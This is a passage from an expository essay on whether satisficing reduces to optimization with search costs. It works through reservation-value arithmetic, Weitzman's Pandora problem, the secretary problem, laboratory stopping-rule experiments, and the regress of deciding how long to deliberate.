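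Suppose the house seller has no deadline, but each offer costs her $200 to obtain. If offers are rescaled so that $10,000 is 0 and $20,000 is 1, the $200 cost becomes c = 0.02. An offer exceeds a with probability 1 − a, and the average excess is then (1 − a)/2. The equation becomes c = (1 − a)²/2, so a = 1 − √(2c). With c = 0.02, a is 0.8, or $18,000. One offer in five is at least that high, so she needs five offers on average. On average, she sells for $19,000 and spends $1,000 on the search, which leaves her with $18,000.

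Other standards leave her with less. If she accepts $16,000 or more, she needs 2.5 offers and sells for $18,000 on average, which leaves $17,500 after search costs. A standard of $19,000 also leaves $17,500, because the average price rises to $19,500 but she needs ten offers. Any standard between $17,500 and $18,500 leaves her within $85 of the best result. If she had used Stigler's method, she would have collected six offers, taken the highest and been left with about $17,370.

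The optimal rule in this model is satisficing in exactly Simon's sense. No other stopping rule does better on average, even one that keeps track of every past offer. But with these costs and offers, a seller who accepts the first offer of at least $16,000 is satisficing without maximizing.

Any standard between the lowest and highest possible offers is optimal at some search cost. A standard of $16,000 is optimal if each offer costs $800, and one of $15,000 is optimal if each offer costs $1,250. A defender of the reduction could therefore reply that the seller's costs must be higher than they look. But if nobody measures the cost separately, an observer can call every such seller an optimizer by assuming whatever cost fits. The reduction is then as empty as the redescriptions that encode a stopping rule in a utility function. Testing it requires knowing or controlling both the cost and the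 distribution of offers, as experimenters can in a laboratory.

### How high the standard goes

The reservation value falls as search gets more expensive, and if each offer costs $5,000 to get, the house seller should accept the first one. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, show that spreading the offers out while keeping the same average raises the reservation value. If offers ranged only from $13,000 to $17,000, the average would still be $15,000, but with a search cost of $200 per offer, her reservation value would be about $15,735 instead of $18,000. A wider spread helps her because she can refuse the low offers and accept a high one.

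When offers have an upper limit, lowering the search cost moves the standard for accepting one towards that limit. If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each costs c to find, the standard is √(2c) below 1, so dividing c by four halves the gap.

Some distributions have no upper limit, such as the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2. The probability that a draw from it exceeds x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Half of all draws are below about 1.41 and the mean is 2, but very large values occasionally occur. The average gain above a is the area under the curve 1/x² from a upwards, which is 1/a. Setting this equal to c gives a = 1/c, as long as c is no more than 1.

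| Cost per draw | Standard, even spread from 0 to 1 | Average number of draws | Standard, Pareto | Average number of draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12.5 | about 156 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.005 | 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 40,000 |

As the cost per draw decreases down the table, the searcher makes more draws under both distributions. With the even spread, her total search cost still falls, from 0.2 to 0.05. With the Pareto distribution it rises from 12.5 to 200, because each time the cost per draw falls to a quarter, she raises her standard fourfold and makes sixteen times as many draws. Her standard has no upper limit under the Pareto distribution, which matters for machines that can examine options at very low cost.

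*Applications. Markov Models* proves the rule optimal for distributions with finite variance, so the proof does not cover this Pareto distribution, which has infinite variance. The same chapter reports a 1970 result by Robbins that covers such cases, but it compares the rule only with rules whose expected loss is finite.

Two people who follow the optimal rule at the same cost per draw can therefore have very different standards for "good enough". At a cost of 0.02, one stops after about five draws with something in the top fifth of what is available, while the other goes through thousands and accepts only the top one in 2,500. Both are satisficing, but the second behaves much more like someone looking for the best.

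### When the situation changes during the search

The standard stays constant only because the searcher's situation does. A deadline changes the situation, and the house seller's acceptance price falls from $16,250 to $15,000 and then to anything at all. McMillan and Rothschild note that the standard can also fall because the searcher uses up a limited stock of options, because a job seeker grows older and has fewer years left to earn a new wage, or because search gets more expensive, for instance when unemployment benefits run out. As the standard falls, an offer the searcher refused earlier may become acceptable, so it matters whether she can go back to it.

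Simon's aspiration levels fall because satisfactory offers have been hard to find. The three-day seller instead lowers her standard because a day has passed, and she would lower it by the same amount whether she had refused an offer of $10,500 or $16,000.

If the searcher knows beforehand how the options differ, she also has to decide which to examine first. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved this problem for a character he called Pandora, who faces a row of closed boxes and may keep only one prize. Each box has its own opening cost and its own known distribution of prizes. Weitzman proved that Pandora should use the equation above to give each box a reservation value, based only on that box's cost and prizes, and open the boxes in descending order of that value. She stops when the best prize so far exceeds the reservation value of every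 box still closed.

Weitzman's example is a company that can develop either or both of two technologies for making the same product, but will use only one. The alpha technology costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega technology costs 20 and will save 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Weitzman also charges interest for development time, which I leave out of the arithmetic.

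Alpha's reservation value solves 15 = ½ × (100 − a), which gives 70. Omega's solves 20 = 0.2 × (240 − a), which gives 140.

The company should therefore try omega first, although alpha on its own is worth 62.5 on average and omega only 28. If the company starts with alpha, it will go on to develop omega whatever happens, because even a saving of 100 is below 140. If it starts with omega, it has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, in which case it doesn't need to spend 15 on alpha. Both orders lead to the same final technology, but starting with omega is worth 78 on average instead of 75. With interest included, the gap is smaller but omega still comes first.

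Simon's account had no theory of the order in which a chess player examines moves. Weitzman's rule supplies an order, and it favours long shots because a big success can end the search early. The standard for stopping also falls with each box Pandora opens, since she opens the most promising ones first. Weitzman warned that the rule doesn't readily generalize, for example to cases where Pandora can learn about one box from the contents of another. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that both the order and the stopping rule can change if Pandora may take a box without looking inside.

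### When the searcher doesn't know the distribution

All these calculations assume that the searcher knows how good the options are likely to be. Stigler noted that a buyer entering a completely new market has no idea how much prices vary, and he left that problem to others. Michael Rothschild, who called a known distribution "a very poor assumption" in any economic setting, addressed it in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown* (1974). His buyer starts with beliefs about which price distributions are likely and updates them by Bayes' rule after each quotation.

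When a buyer doesn't know how prices are distributed, each quotation is both an offer she can accept and evidence about what other shops charge. *Expected-Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning* (Harstad and Postlewaite, 1979) describes an example from Rothschild in which prices can be 1, 2 or 3, and each quotation costs 0.01. The buyer believes that either every shop charges 3, or 99% of shops charge 1 and the rest charge 2. If the first shop quotes 3, she concludes that they all do, and buys. If it quotes 2, she concludes that nearly all the others charge 1, and keeps looking. Because her optimal rule accepts a price of 3 but refuses a price of 2, no aspiration level can describe it, and she isn't a satisficer.

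McCall's paper also covered a searcher who learns from offers, and he wrote that the policy was still to accept an offer if it is at least as good as the expected result of continuing. That is correct, but for this searcher the expected result of continuing depends on the offer itself, so the rule may not give a single cutoff.

Rothschild found that a cutoff remains optimal under certain conditions, mainly that the buyer's beliefs are Dirichlet, meaning that seeing one price doesn't alter the relative chances of the others. The cutoff may then change as she learns, but at each point she accepts every price below it. Harstad and Postlewaite show that even this isn't always enough if the buyer also decides how much to buy and searching uses up her leisure time. Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak (2014) write in *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search* that most later work on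 consumer search has neglected the problem and continued to assume that buyers know the distribution of prices.

Learning also brings the optimal rule closer to Simon's in one respect. Rothschild's buyers generally become discouraged as they meet high prices, and become willing to accept more of them. After some finite number of shops, a buyer who still hasn't bought will take any price. This resembles the falling aspiration levels in Simon's model, but here the fall is optimal. However, Rothschild's buyer, who knows less than McCall's worker, has to calculate far more. She has to begin with a probability for every possible price distribution and work out the value of continuing after every possible series of quotations.

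### Hiring the best applicant

In the secretary problem, the optimal rule is still to stop at the first option that meets a standard, even though the chooser has no search costs and doesn't need to know how the options' values are distributed. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order. She can rank those she has seen but knows nothing about the rest, and she can't go back to anyone she has rejected. The search succeeds only if she hires the best applicant.

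The optimal rule is to reject the first fraction x of the applicants and then hire the next one who is better than everyone before. Suppose there are many applicants and the best comes after a fraction t of the others, with t greater than x. The employer will reach her only if nobody between x and t was hired. That happens when the best of the earlier applicants was among those rejected automatically, which has probability x/t. Adding this up over all positions from x to 1 gives a success probability of −x ln x. This is highest at x = 1/e, or about 37%, where the probability of success is also about 37%. With only three applicants, the employer should reject the first and hire the next one who is better, which succeeds half the time, compared with a third of the time for hiring at random.

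The employer's aspiration level is the best applicant among the first 37%, and she takes the first later applicant who exceeds it. She is satisficing even though she only wants the best applicant. She stops because she can't call anyone back, so if she continued she might lose the best one.

The rule often fails. If the best applicant is among the first 37%, nobody later can exceed the standard, and the employer ends up with whoever comes last. Ferguson reports that an employer who could see each applicant's score and knew the distribution of scores could hire the best about 58% of the time. He also distinguishes this problem from the house seller's, because the employer's payoff depends only on rank. An employer who would be nearly as happy with the second-best applicant has a different problem and shouldn't use the 37% rule.

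### Simon's objection

Simon derived the optimal acceptance price, then asked what the seller would need to know to find it. She can use an acceptance price without knowing any probabilities, but to work out the best one she needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of offers in every later period that matters.

Mistakes about the distribution can be much more expensive than small errors in the standard. Suppose the seller who pays $200 an offer thinks that offers range from $12,000 to $22,000, when they really range from $10,000 to $20,000. She calculates a reservation value of $20,000 and never sells the house. If she errs by the same amount in the other direction, she sets her standard at $16,000 and loses only $500. McCall drew the same contrast between workers who are too optimistic about wages and stay unemployed too long, and those who are too pessimistic and stop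 searching too soon.

Simon proposed that a seller without this information would use "a more bumbling kind of rationality". She assumes there is some price at which she could certainly sell by a given date. She starts with a high acceptance price, watches the offers, and gradually adjusts the price until she accepts one, without calculating probabilities.

Simon didn't work out how well a falling standard performs, but the house seller example gives some idea. Suppose she starts at $20,000 and lowers her standard by $1,000 after each refusal. If offers range from $10,000 to $20,000 and each costs $200 to get, she is left with about $17,240 on average after search costs, compared with $18,000 under the optimal rule. If she is too optimistic and starts at $22,000, she spends another $400 on two more offers but still sells the house, whereas an optimizer who made the same mistake and never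 revised her beliefs would not. The example shows why a seller who is unsure of the market might want a falling standard, but it doesn't show that such a rule is good enough in general, since a different starting price or step would change the figures.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon complained that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization" by equating the cost of search with its marginal return. He added that he had shown the same formal equivalence himself with the house seller. He argued that the theory of search did not need maximization, and that this was fortunate because maximizing would require a person to estimate the marginal costs and returns of search in a situation already too complex for her.

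Simon accepted the mathematics of reducing satisficing to optimization with search costs, but rejected it as an account of how people decide. He allowed that, in the long run, choosing with aspiration levels that adapt to experience might be equivalent to choosing optimally with those costs included. If so, the reservation value could predict where people's standards settle even though nobody calculates it.

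## Whether people's stopping rules are the optimal ones

If people who satisfice are maximizing what they get minus what the search costs, their standards should follow the reservation value. A house seller should raise the lowest offer she will accept when offers are cheap to get, lower it as a deadline approaches, and leave it unchanged when nothing relevant has changed. Sales records rarely show whether she does this, because they don't include her lowest acceptable offer or her search costs, so researchers have tested these predictions in the laboratory.

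### Prizes hidden in sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) had students at New York University choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 prizes. Each prize was written out in words as a sum with either 3 or 7 additions and subtractions. The prizes averaged about $4, with a few much larger ones, and the students saw a graph of the distribution beforehand. They could take as long as they liked.

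In these standard rounds, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best prize almost 38% of the time and lost $3.12 a round on average. They missed it in 7% of rounds with ten short sums and in 65% of rounds with forty long ones.

A second experiment, with 76 students, also recorded provisional choices, because a final choice alone doesn't show whether a student stopped early or added incorrectly. Each student had two minutes and could change her selection at any time. The computer paid her the prize she had selected at one random moment, revealed only afterwards, so it was in her interest to keep the best prize she had found so far selected.

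Someone who works out one sum at a time and keeps the best should switch only to higher prizes. By this test, 68 of the 76 students fitted one-at-a-time search better than 95% of simulated students who switched at random. A satisficer should also keep searching while her best prize is below her standard and stop once it is above. Caplin and colleagues estimated one standard for each type of list, allowing for some random variation. These standards matched about 86% of decisions to stop or continue with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with 50% if people stopped arbitrarily.

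Two other explanations fit the results less well. If students had searched for a fixed time, those who found a large prize early would have kept searching, but they stopped quickly. If students had read every sum and made mistakes, the mistakes would have had to be very large. Even then, a simulation with errors fitted to the students' choices missed the best of forty long sums only 44% of the time, while students in the second experiment missed it 81% of the time. Most of the students seem to have been satisficing, at least approximately.

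### What moved the standard and what should have

In the standard rounds, the optimal threshold for stopping comes from the same equation as McCall's reservation value, with mental effort as the search cost. The threshold should be lower for long sums, which take more effort. The length of the list should make no difference, because whether the next sum is worth working out depends on how much effort it takes and what it might add up to, not on how many sums follow it.

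The table gives the estimated standards in both experiments, excluding students who never switched or whose choices didn't fit a standard. The last column, calculated from the distribution of prizes, gives the cost per sum at which students' estimated standard in the standard rounds would be optimal for someone who cares only about money and effort.

| List | Standard, provisional-choice rounds | Standard, standard rounds | Cost per sum that would make it optimal |
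| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 short sums | $10.17 | $10.05 | 32 cents |
| 20 short sums | $11.22 | $11.73 | 21 cents |
| 40 short sums | $15.15 | $16.38 | 6 cents |
| 10 long sums | $6.34 | $8.41 | 48 cents |
| 20 long sums | $8.92 | $8.39 | 49 cents |
| 40 long sums | $10.07 | $10.39 | 29 cents |

The students' standards were lower for long sums, as the theory predicts. But they also rose with the length of the list, which the theory doesn't predict. For these standards to be optimal, a short sum would have to take five times as much effort in a list of ten as in a list of forty. A simpler explanation is that students aimed for a prize close to the best they expected in the list. The best of ten such prizes is worth about $12 on average, and the best of forty about $17.

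The provisional-choice rounds provide another test. As the two minutes passed, the computer's random moment was increasingly likely to have gone by, so further search was less likely to improve the prize. The optimal standard is therefore lower than in the standard rounds and falls over time. The estimated standards were lower for four of the six types of list, though only two of the differences were statistically significant. Students also missed the best prize more often in these rounds, and in a further experiment the time limit accounted for only part of this.

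Within a round, however, Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the standard fell. If a student stops at one prize but keeps searching after finding another, a fixed standard implies that the prize she stopped at is larger. A falling standard implies this only if she stopped at that prize earlier in a round than she continued past the other. If the standard were falling, restricting the comparison to such cases should have removed contradictions, but the share of contradictions rose from 24% to 32%.

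Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations, as Simon proposed, instead of working out the best standard for each task. Outside the laboratory, people seldom know the distribution, so looking at more options in a longer list helps them learn what is available. The students may have kept this habit even though the graph made it unnecessary.

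People also searched in an order that was only partly optimal. In another experiment, 21 students saw short and long sums on the same list and knew that a sum's value was unrelated to its length or its position on the screen. Under Weitzman's rule, they should have started with the shortest sums, which were the easiest to examine. Eleven students tended to do this, but fourteen tended to work from the top of the screen to the bottom, including eight who did both.

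### Standards that fall during the search

In McCall's model the optimal standard stays constant, yet studies of unemployed people suggest that the wage they will accept falls as they search, perhaps because their circumstances change. In *Real-Time Search in the Laboratory and the Market*, Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2011) ran an experiment that removed such changes. Offers reached each student at random intervals, every second of searching cost a little, and payoffs lost value at a constant rate. When an offer arrived, the computer hid it and asked for the lowest amount she would take. If the offer was higher, she received the amount offered, so she had no reason to misstate her standard.

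In the first search, students' initial standards averaged 102% of the optimal value. But their standards then fell by about one experimental dollar every five seconds, while the optimal standard averaged about 13 dollars. Between offers, students lowered their standard 64% of the time and raised it 15% of the time.

Participants in Brown and colleagues' experiment don't seem to have lowered their standards because they learned that offers were poor, since their standards went most of the way back up when they began a new search under the same conditions. To find the cause, Brown and colleagues had one group pay for offers that arrived immediately and another wait for offers but pay nothing. Standards fell in both groups, but more than twice as fast in the group that waited. The behaviour resembles Simon's falling aspiration levels more than McCall's constant standard, although standards fell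 mainly because time passed. Fu, Sefton and Upward (2017), in *Social comparisons in job search*, also found that standards declined during a search, at similar rates whether or not people could see how a partner was doing.

A falling standard can be optimal when the searcher doesn't know the distribution of offers, as with Rothschild's discouraged buyers. Casner (2020), in *Learning while shopping*, gave people problems of this kind and found that their standards fell as the theory predicts. But many people started with a high standard to see what offers were like before adjusting it, which is not the optimal strategy under the theory.

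### A fixed number of offers

When the number of offers is fixed, the optimal standard falls slowly at first and steeply near the end. In *A Linear Threshold Model for Optimal Stopping Behavior*, Baumann, Singmann and colleagues (2020) asked 129 people to buy plane tickets. The buyers saw up to ten prices one at a time, couldn't go back to one they had refused, and had to take the tenth if they refused the first nine. They lowered their standards at a steady rate instead, raising the highest price they would accept by about the same amount after each refusal.

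As a result, they accepted tickets too readily at the start and were too choosy at the end. They took the ninth ticket 28% of the time, when an optimal buyer would take it 50% of the time. Even so, they earned only 6% less than an optimal buyer would.

A second experiment varied how common cheap tickets were. An optimal buyer would search longer when they were plentiful than when they were rare, while a buyer using the best straight-line rule would do the opposite. People followed the straight-line pattern. They adapted to the task by adjusting the line's starting point and slope to suit the prices, but they stayed within this simple kind of rule.

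People's standards don't always fall in a straight line. Sin, Seon and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective optimality in finite sequential decision-making*, showed people up to five random numbers between 0 and 150, one at a time, and let them keep one. The lowest number people would accept fell on average by 4.7, then 5.4, then 15.4. This curve has roughly the optimal shape, but people's standards were about 8.5 too high on average.

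Other groups saw up to two, five or ten numbers. When only one number is left, the optimal standard is 75 for all three groups, because the last number is worth 75 on average. The groups' actual standards at that point were 79, 90 and 94. People who started with more chances set higher standards, just as the students in New York did with longer lists.

The most favourable evidence for optimal search comes from Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*. They had 177 students sell an imaginary item for offers between 0 and 1,000. A student could see up to four or up to ten offers, and each one after the first cost 10. In some rounds she could also pay a fee to "freeze" an offer, which kept it available while she searched. An optimal seller freezes less often with ten offers than with four, although freezing might seem more useful when there are more offers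 to come. With a fee of 10 and no other way to return to an offer, she would freeze one in 72% of rounds with four offers and 38% of rounds with ten. Students did so in 38% and 26%, which was less often than optimal, but they also froze offers less often with ten than with four.

When students could see up to ten offers but could not freeze an offer or return to an earlier one, they looked at 3.5 on average instead of the optimal 3.9 and earned about 820 instead of 850. Marcu and Noussair compared the optimal model with models of regret, limited foresight, risk aversion and the failure to ignore money already spent. None did better overall than the optimal model, and they concluded that economists are justified in assuming optimal search.

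The small loss in earnings is weak evidence for that conclusion, since people can do nearly as well without following the optimal rule. The ticket buyers, for example, lost only 6% with a rule of the wrong shape. The freezing result is better evidence, because the optimal model made a surprising and correct prediction. But the comparison of models didn't include a straight-line rule, so it doesn't show that students were optimizing rather than using a good shortcut.

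### Practice

In the secretary problem, where only hiring the best applicant counts, the optimal employer automatically rejects the first 37% of applicants. Seale and Rapoport (1997) studied how people handle this problem in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*. Baumann and colleagues summarize that experiment and an earlier one as showing that people use a similar rule but start accepting applicants too soon. *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* also found that people stopped early when they earned more for better applicants, rather than earning only for the best. The participants' choices fitted a series of standards, which is also the form of the optimal rule.

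Practice didn't help Seale and Rapoport's participants, and the ticket buyers didn't improve over 200 rounds. People may keep stopping too soon partly because, as Casner suggests, they rarely find out what they missed. For example, someone who accepts the third offer usually doesn't see the fourth.

However, in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues found that thousands of players who searched repeatedly from the same distribution improved rapidly, performing close to optimally within a few games. People can therefore sometimes learn good stopping rules through experience, as Simon allowed. This makes the cost-inclusive reduction more plausible for choices that people make often under stable conditions than for selling a house, which most people do only a few times.

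### Choosing whether to satisfice

*When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) tests a theory of when satisficing is the right method, which bears on the choice-of-method reduction. The economist Charles Manski proposed this theory for someone who knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs but no probabilities. She can take an arbitrary option for free, pay K to find the highest payoff, or pay k to learn whether any payoff reaches a level she names. Manski calls the third choice satisficing, although it checks the whole set at once instead of going through the options one by one.

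Manski's chooser minimizes her maximum regret, which is the furthest she could fall short of the best possible result. If she satisfices, she should ask for the midpoint of the range that is still possible, and keep doing so until halving the range again would gain her less than k, the cost of asking. If payoffs lie between 1 and 100 and k is 5, she should ask four times. This costs 20 and leaves a range of about 6, so her maximum regret is about 26. If K, the cost of finding the highest payoff, is less than about 26, she should find the highest payoff instead.

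The experiment gave 48 people 100 problems each. They were better at setting a standard than at deciding whether to use one. They chose the recommended method 56% of the time. When the theory recommended paying for the highest payoff, they did so in fewer than 10% of cases and usually took the free option. Those who satisficed generally asked too few questions. The levels they named were somewhat too high but close to the midpoint.

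The participants also earned more than they would have by following Manski's theory, averaging 31.8 units per problem instead of 24.3. Hey and colleagues paid them according to their average income, so they may have been trying to maximize that rather than minimize regret. The results count against Manski's theory as a description of these people, but they don't show that the participants chose badly by their own standards.

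### Whether mental costs can rescue the optimal model

Someone who thinks people search optimally can reply that the experimenters overlooked some of the burdens of searching, such as the boredom of waiting and the fatigue of doing arithmetic. Brown and colleagues explain their results this way. They show that the optimal standard falls if searching becomes less pleasant as it goes on, and they note that one can adjust the assumed change in pleasantness to fit the observed decline in standards. The explanation is plausible because waiting lowered standards more than spending did. But they inferred the change in pleasantness from the falling standards and didn't measure it separately.

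Suppose the house seller's offers are spread evenly from $10,000 to $20,000, and the least she will accept is $18,000 for the first offer and $17,900 from the second onwards. This is optimal if getting the second offer costs her about $120 in money and annoyance and each later one about $220. Other small declines would be optimal with other costs, so unmeasured costs can make many falling standards look optimal, just as they can for fixed standards.

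If costs can't be negative, the model still rules out some stopping rules. Suppose her standard drops from $18,000 to $17,000 after one refusal. Before she sees the second offer, she can expect $17,450 from it and any later search, not counting the cost of getting the second offer. Refusing $17,900 on the first day would make sense only if the enjoyment of getting a second offer were worth at least $450 to her. Mental costs also can't explain standards that are too high, like those in the experiment by Sin and colleagues, because any cost of waiting is a reason to accept less. Adding a waiting cost to their model didn't improve its fit in that experiment.

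A stricter test is to estimate the cost in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. In the standard rounds with short sums, people's standard for lists of ten was $10.05, which implies a cost of 32 cents a sum. At that cost, their standard for lists of forty should have been the same, but it was $16.38. A defender of the model could suppose that sums take less effort in longer lists, but would need independent evidence, such as faster arithmetic. If the cost can be chosen separately to fit each result, no result could refute the model. Other adjustments, such as for risk aversion, need independent evidence too. In a job-search experiment, McGee took people's risk preferences into account and found that women's early standards were still too low to be optimal, while men's were not.

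Sin and colleagues defend a kind of optimality by changing what people are assumed to maximize. In their model, people judge each number as a gain or loss relative to what they expected, and choose optimally given those feelings. Someone who starts with ten chances expects more than someone who starts with two, so she holds out for more even when both have one chance left. The model is more informative than a utility function that merely encodes a stopping rule, because the researchers used results from the five-number group to predict the standards of the other two groups. But it supports redescription rather than the cost-inclusive reduction, because the people in it don't maximize their winnings minus the cost of searching.

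## The cost of deciding how to decide

A house seller who wants the best possible standard for accepting an offer has to put effort into working it out before any offers arrive. According to the choice-of-method reduction, an optimizer who took this effort into account would choose to satisfice. This means both that the effort of thinking favours a simple method over careful calculation and that the simple method is satisficing.

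### Thinking until it stops paying

The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation takes more effort than it is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician I. J. Good observed in a 1951 lecture, reprinted as *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992), that applying the rules of rational behaviour takes time and effort, which people have an interest in limiting. He later used the name "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while taking into account the time and effort of thinking.

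In 1964, William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision", in which a person refines her calculations until the cost of refining them further equals the expected gain. Conlisk (1996) writes this as a maximization problem in *Why Bounded Rationality?*. Let T be the amount of thinking, C the cost of each unit of it, X(T) the decision she reaches after that much thinking, and Π the payoff. She chooses T to maximize E[Π(X(T))] − C·T. If C is very high, she uses a rule of thumb without thinking at all, and if C is zero, she keeps thinking until she finds the perfect decision.

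Suppose the house seller has a rule-of-thumb standard that will lose her $400 on average compared with the best one. Each hour of calculation halves the remaining loss, and her time is worth $60 an hour. The loss and her time together cost $400 if she does no calculation, $260 after one hour, $220 after two and $230 after three. She should therefore stop after two hours, knowing that her standard is probably not the best. As Conlisk stresses, such a person is far from perfectly rational, even though she spends the right amount of time thinking.

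However, she stops calculating because the gain from a third hour wouldn't be worth the time, not because her answer has reached a set level of quality. She therefore isn't satisficing when she chooses how long to think.

### The regress

The seller could choose two hours only because she knew how quickly calculation would improve her standard. The objection to optimally imperfect decisions starts from this knowledge:

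1. The best amount of thinking depends on how much more thinking would help, so finding it is itself a decision problem.
2. Solving that problem takes thought, which has a cost.
3. Someone who counts every cost must count this one too, and so must decide how long to spend deciding how long to think.
4. This new problem also takes thought to solve, often more than the one before, so the same steps apply again.

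If the premises are right, the seller can never finish an optimization that includes all her costs. At some level she has to decide some other way, such as by guessing.

In her case, thinking for two hours is only $40 better than thinking for one. At $60 an hour, it isn't worth spending more than 40 minutes to discover this, but she can't know that until she has discovered it. If discovering it takes her four hours, her total cost rises to $460, and she would have done better to use her rule of thumb and not think at all.

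Conlisk calls the original problem P and the problem with deliberation cost included F(P), so the regress runs P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on. He asks why a person who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often more complicated. Savage had suspected in 1954 that treating calculation as an act to decide on would lead to a "fruitless and endless regression". In 1975 the economist Sidney Winter wrote that an optimization that took its own costs into account seemed to involve "the logical difficulties of self-reference". Conlisk could find only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, including Mongin and Walliser's *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision* (1988).

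For practical purposes, Conlisk recommends that economists study P and F(P) and ignore the rest. This is sensible if the stakes shrink from one level to the next. In the seller's case, two hours of thinking are $180 better than none but only $40 better than a reasonable guess of one hour, so a poor decision about how long to plan her thinking might cost very little. But anyone who stops at F(P) for this reason has accepted a good-enough answer about how long to think, without showing that it is the best one.

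Conlisk also considers whether people might learn the right amount of thinking through practice. This would require conditions he calls delicate, in which people face a series of problems that stay hard enough that thinking takes effort, while the best amount of thinking stays the same.

### Whether the regress is harmful

An infinite regress is not always a defect. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, gives the example of common knowledge in game theory, where each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, and so on without end. Theorists can define common knowledge without going through the levels. Mongin proposes that a regress of decisions is harmless if the recommendation stays the same from some level on.

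He then describes a firm for which it never does. Suppose its best output is 100 units when the wage is $20 and 60 units when the wage is $30. The firm pays programmers to write its production rule, and a rule with two possible outputs costs more than a rule with one. So the firm would save money by using the rule "always produce 100" when the wage is $20 and "always produce 60" when it is $30. But choosing between these two rules according to the wage is a new rule with two possible results, and it also costs money to program. At the next level, a rule that ignores the wage looks cheaper again, and so on.

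If all single-output rules cost the same, however, the firm produces the same amount at every level, and only the rule for choosing that amount changes. The example shows that optimizers can never finish accounting for their own costs, but it doesn't show that this leads them to bad decisions.

Some defenders of optimization reply that every method of deciding has this problem, including satisficing. Mongin agrees that every method leads to a regress, but argues that some regresses settle. For example, a firm could optimize up to some level and then keep whatever rule it has. This routine never overturns itself, although Mongin admits that it might be grossly inefficient. Other defenders reply that people think only a few levels deep. Mongin answers that people who stop optimizing at some level are not really optimizers.

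Satisficing is easier to apply to itself than optimizing is. A seller who satisfices can ask whether her way of setting a standard is good enough and stop if it is, whereas an optimizer would have to compare it with every other way. But this doesn't make satisficing the best method. Mongin himself describes the regress as an argument, not an impossibility theorem, and says that it works only if the burden of proof is on those who defend optimization.

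### Not knowing what one's knowledge implies

Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, distinguishes two ways in which real people fall short of perfect rationality. One, which he calls costly rationality, involves costs that fit into an ordinary decision problem, such as those of gathering, storing and communicating information, and even of routine computation. For example, an army that tests artillery shells by firing them destroys every shell it tests. It can save shells by deciding after each shot whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. Calculating when to stop may be difficult, but standard decision theory covers it.

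Truly bounded rationality means not knowing everything that follows from what one knows. A researcher may have all the existing evidence about several drugs and still not know which testing plan is best given that evidence. Radner suspected that this kind of uncertainty matters at least as much in business as uncertainty about facts.

Uncertainty about what follows logically from one's own knowledge is hard to include in a theory of optimal thinking. Standard probability theory assigns a probability of 1 to anything that follows logically from what a person is certain of. In Savage's example of a bet on a remote digit of π, the bettor would therefore already be certain of the digit. Computing it could teach her nothing, so the theory can't explain why she might pay to have it computed or decide that the answer wasn't worth the price. Savage suspected that allowing for the cost of thinking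 would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it. Radner knew of no generally accepted account of rationality under such uncertainty, but he cited a draft of Lipman's *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999) as a start.

The two-hour solution to the seller's problem assumes that the benefit of thinking is known, as it would be for an ordinary expense. But if she doesn't know what her information implies, she probably doesn't know how much she would gain by thinking about it.

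### Lipman's fixed point

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, offers a solution to the regress. In one of his examples, a person can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number isn't prime and nothing if it is. She can see the number, but she can't tell whether it is prime.

If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, each choice is worth $100 to her. If she could find out first, she would take the prize when it was $200 and the $100 otherwise, which is worth $150 on average. A test is therefore worth up to $50, and running one is a third option. But she may not know how long the test takes or whether her calculator can run it. She could find out, perhaps by buying a book of algorithms, but she may be unsure about that option too.

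Lipman describes this process with two operations. One takes a set of options and returns everything the person is unsure about in them. The other takes that uncertainty and returns everything she could do to reduce it. Repeating them adds more and more options. A fixed point is a set that no longer grows, because it already includes every way she has of learning about any option in it.

Going through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on without end does not generally produce a fixed point. A person could plan to start with a computation from the first level, then do one that appears only at the second, and so on for as long as she keeps thinking. No numbered level contains this plan. Lipman therefore extends the levels beyond the infinite list, using the transfinite numbers of set theory. He proves that the set of options eventually stops growing if there is a limit on how much any one computation can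 reveal. He then assumes that the person chooses from this set whichever option seems best to her.

This result shows that a theorist can consistently describe someone as having limited rationality and as choosing optimally given her limits, contrary to the charge that such a description must leave out some further decision. Lipman makes clear that the proof shows a fixed point exists but not how to construct it, and that it takes the person's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. The theorist works through the levels so that the person choosing doesn't have to. Even at the fixed point, no procedure can remove her uncertainty about that procedure. Conlisk doubted that the limit of such a sequence would correspond to any problem a real decision maker faces.

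Lipman's result is also too general to support the choice-of-method reduction. His model would represent the seller as choosing the option that seemed best to her whether she took the first offer above $16,000 without further thought or calculated for a week. The model therefore gives no reason to expect an optimizer to choose satisficing over any other method, and is closer to a redescription of whatever she does.

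### Letting a designer choose the method

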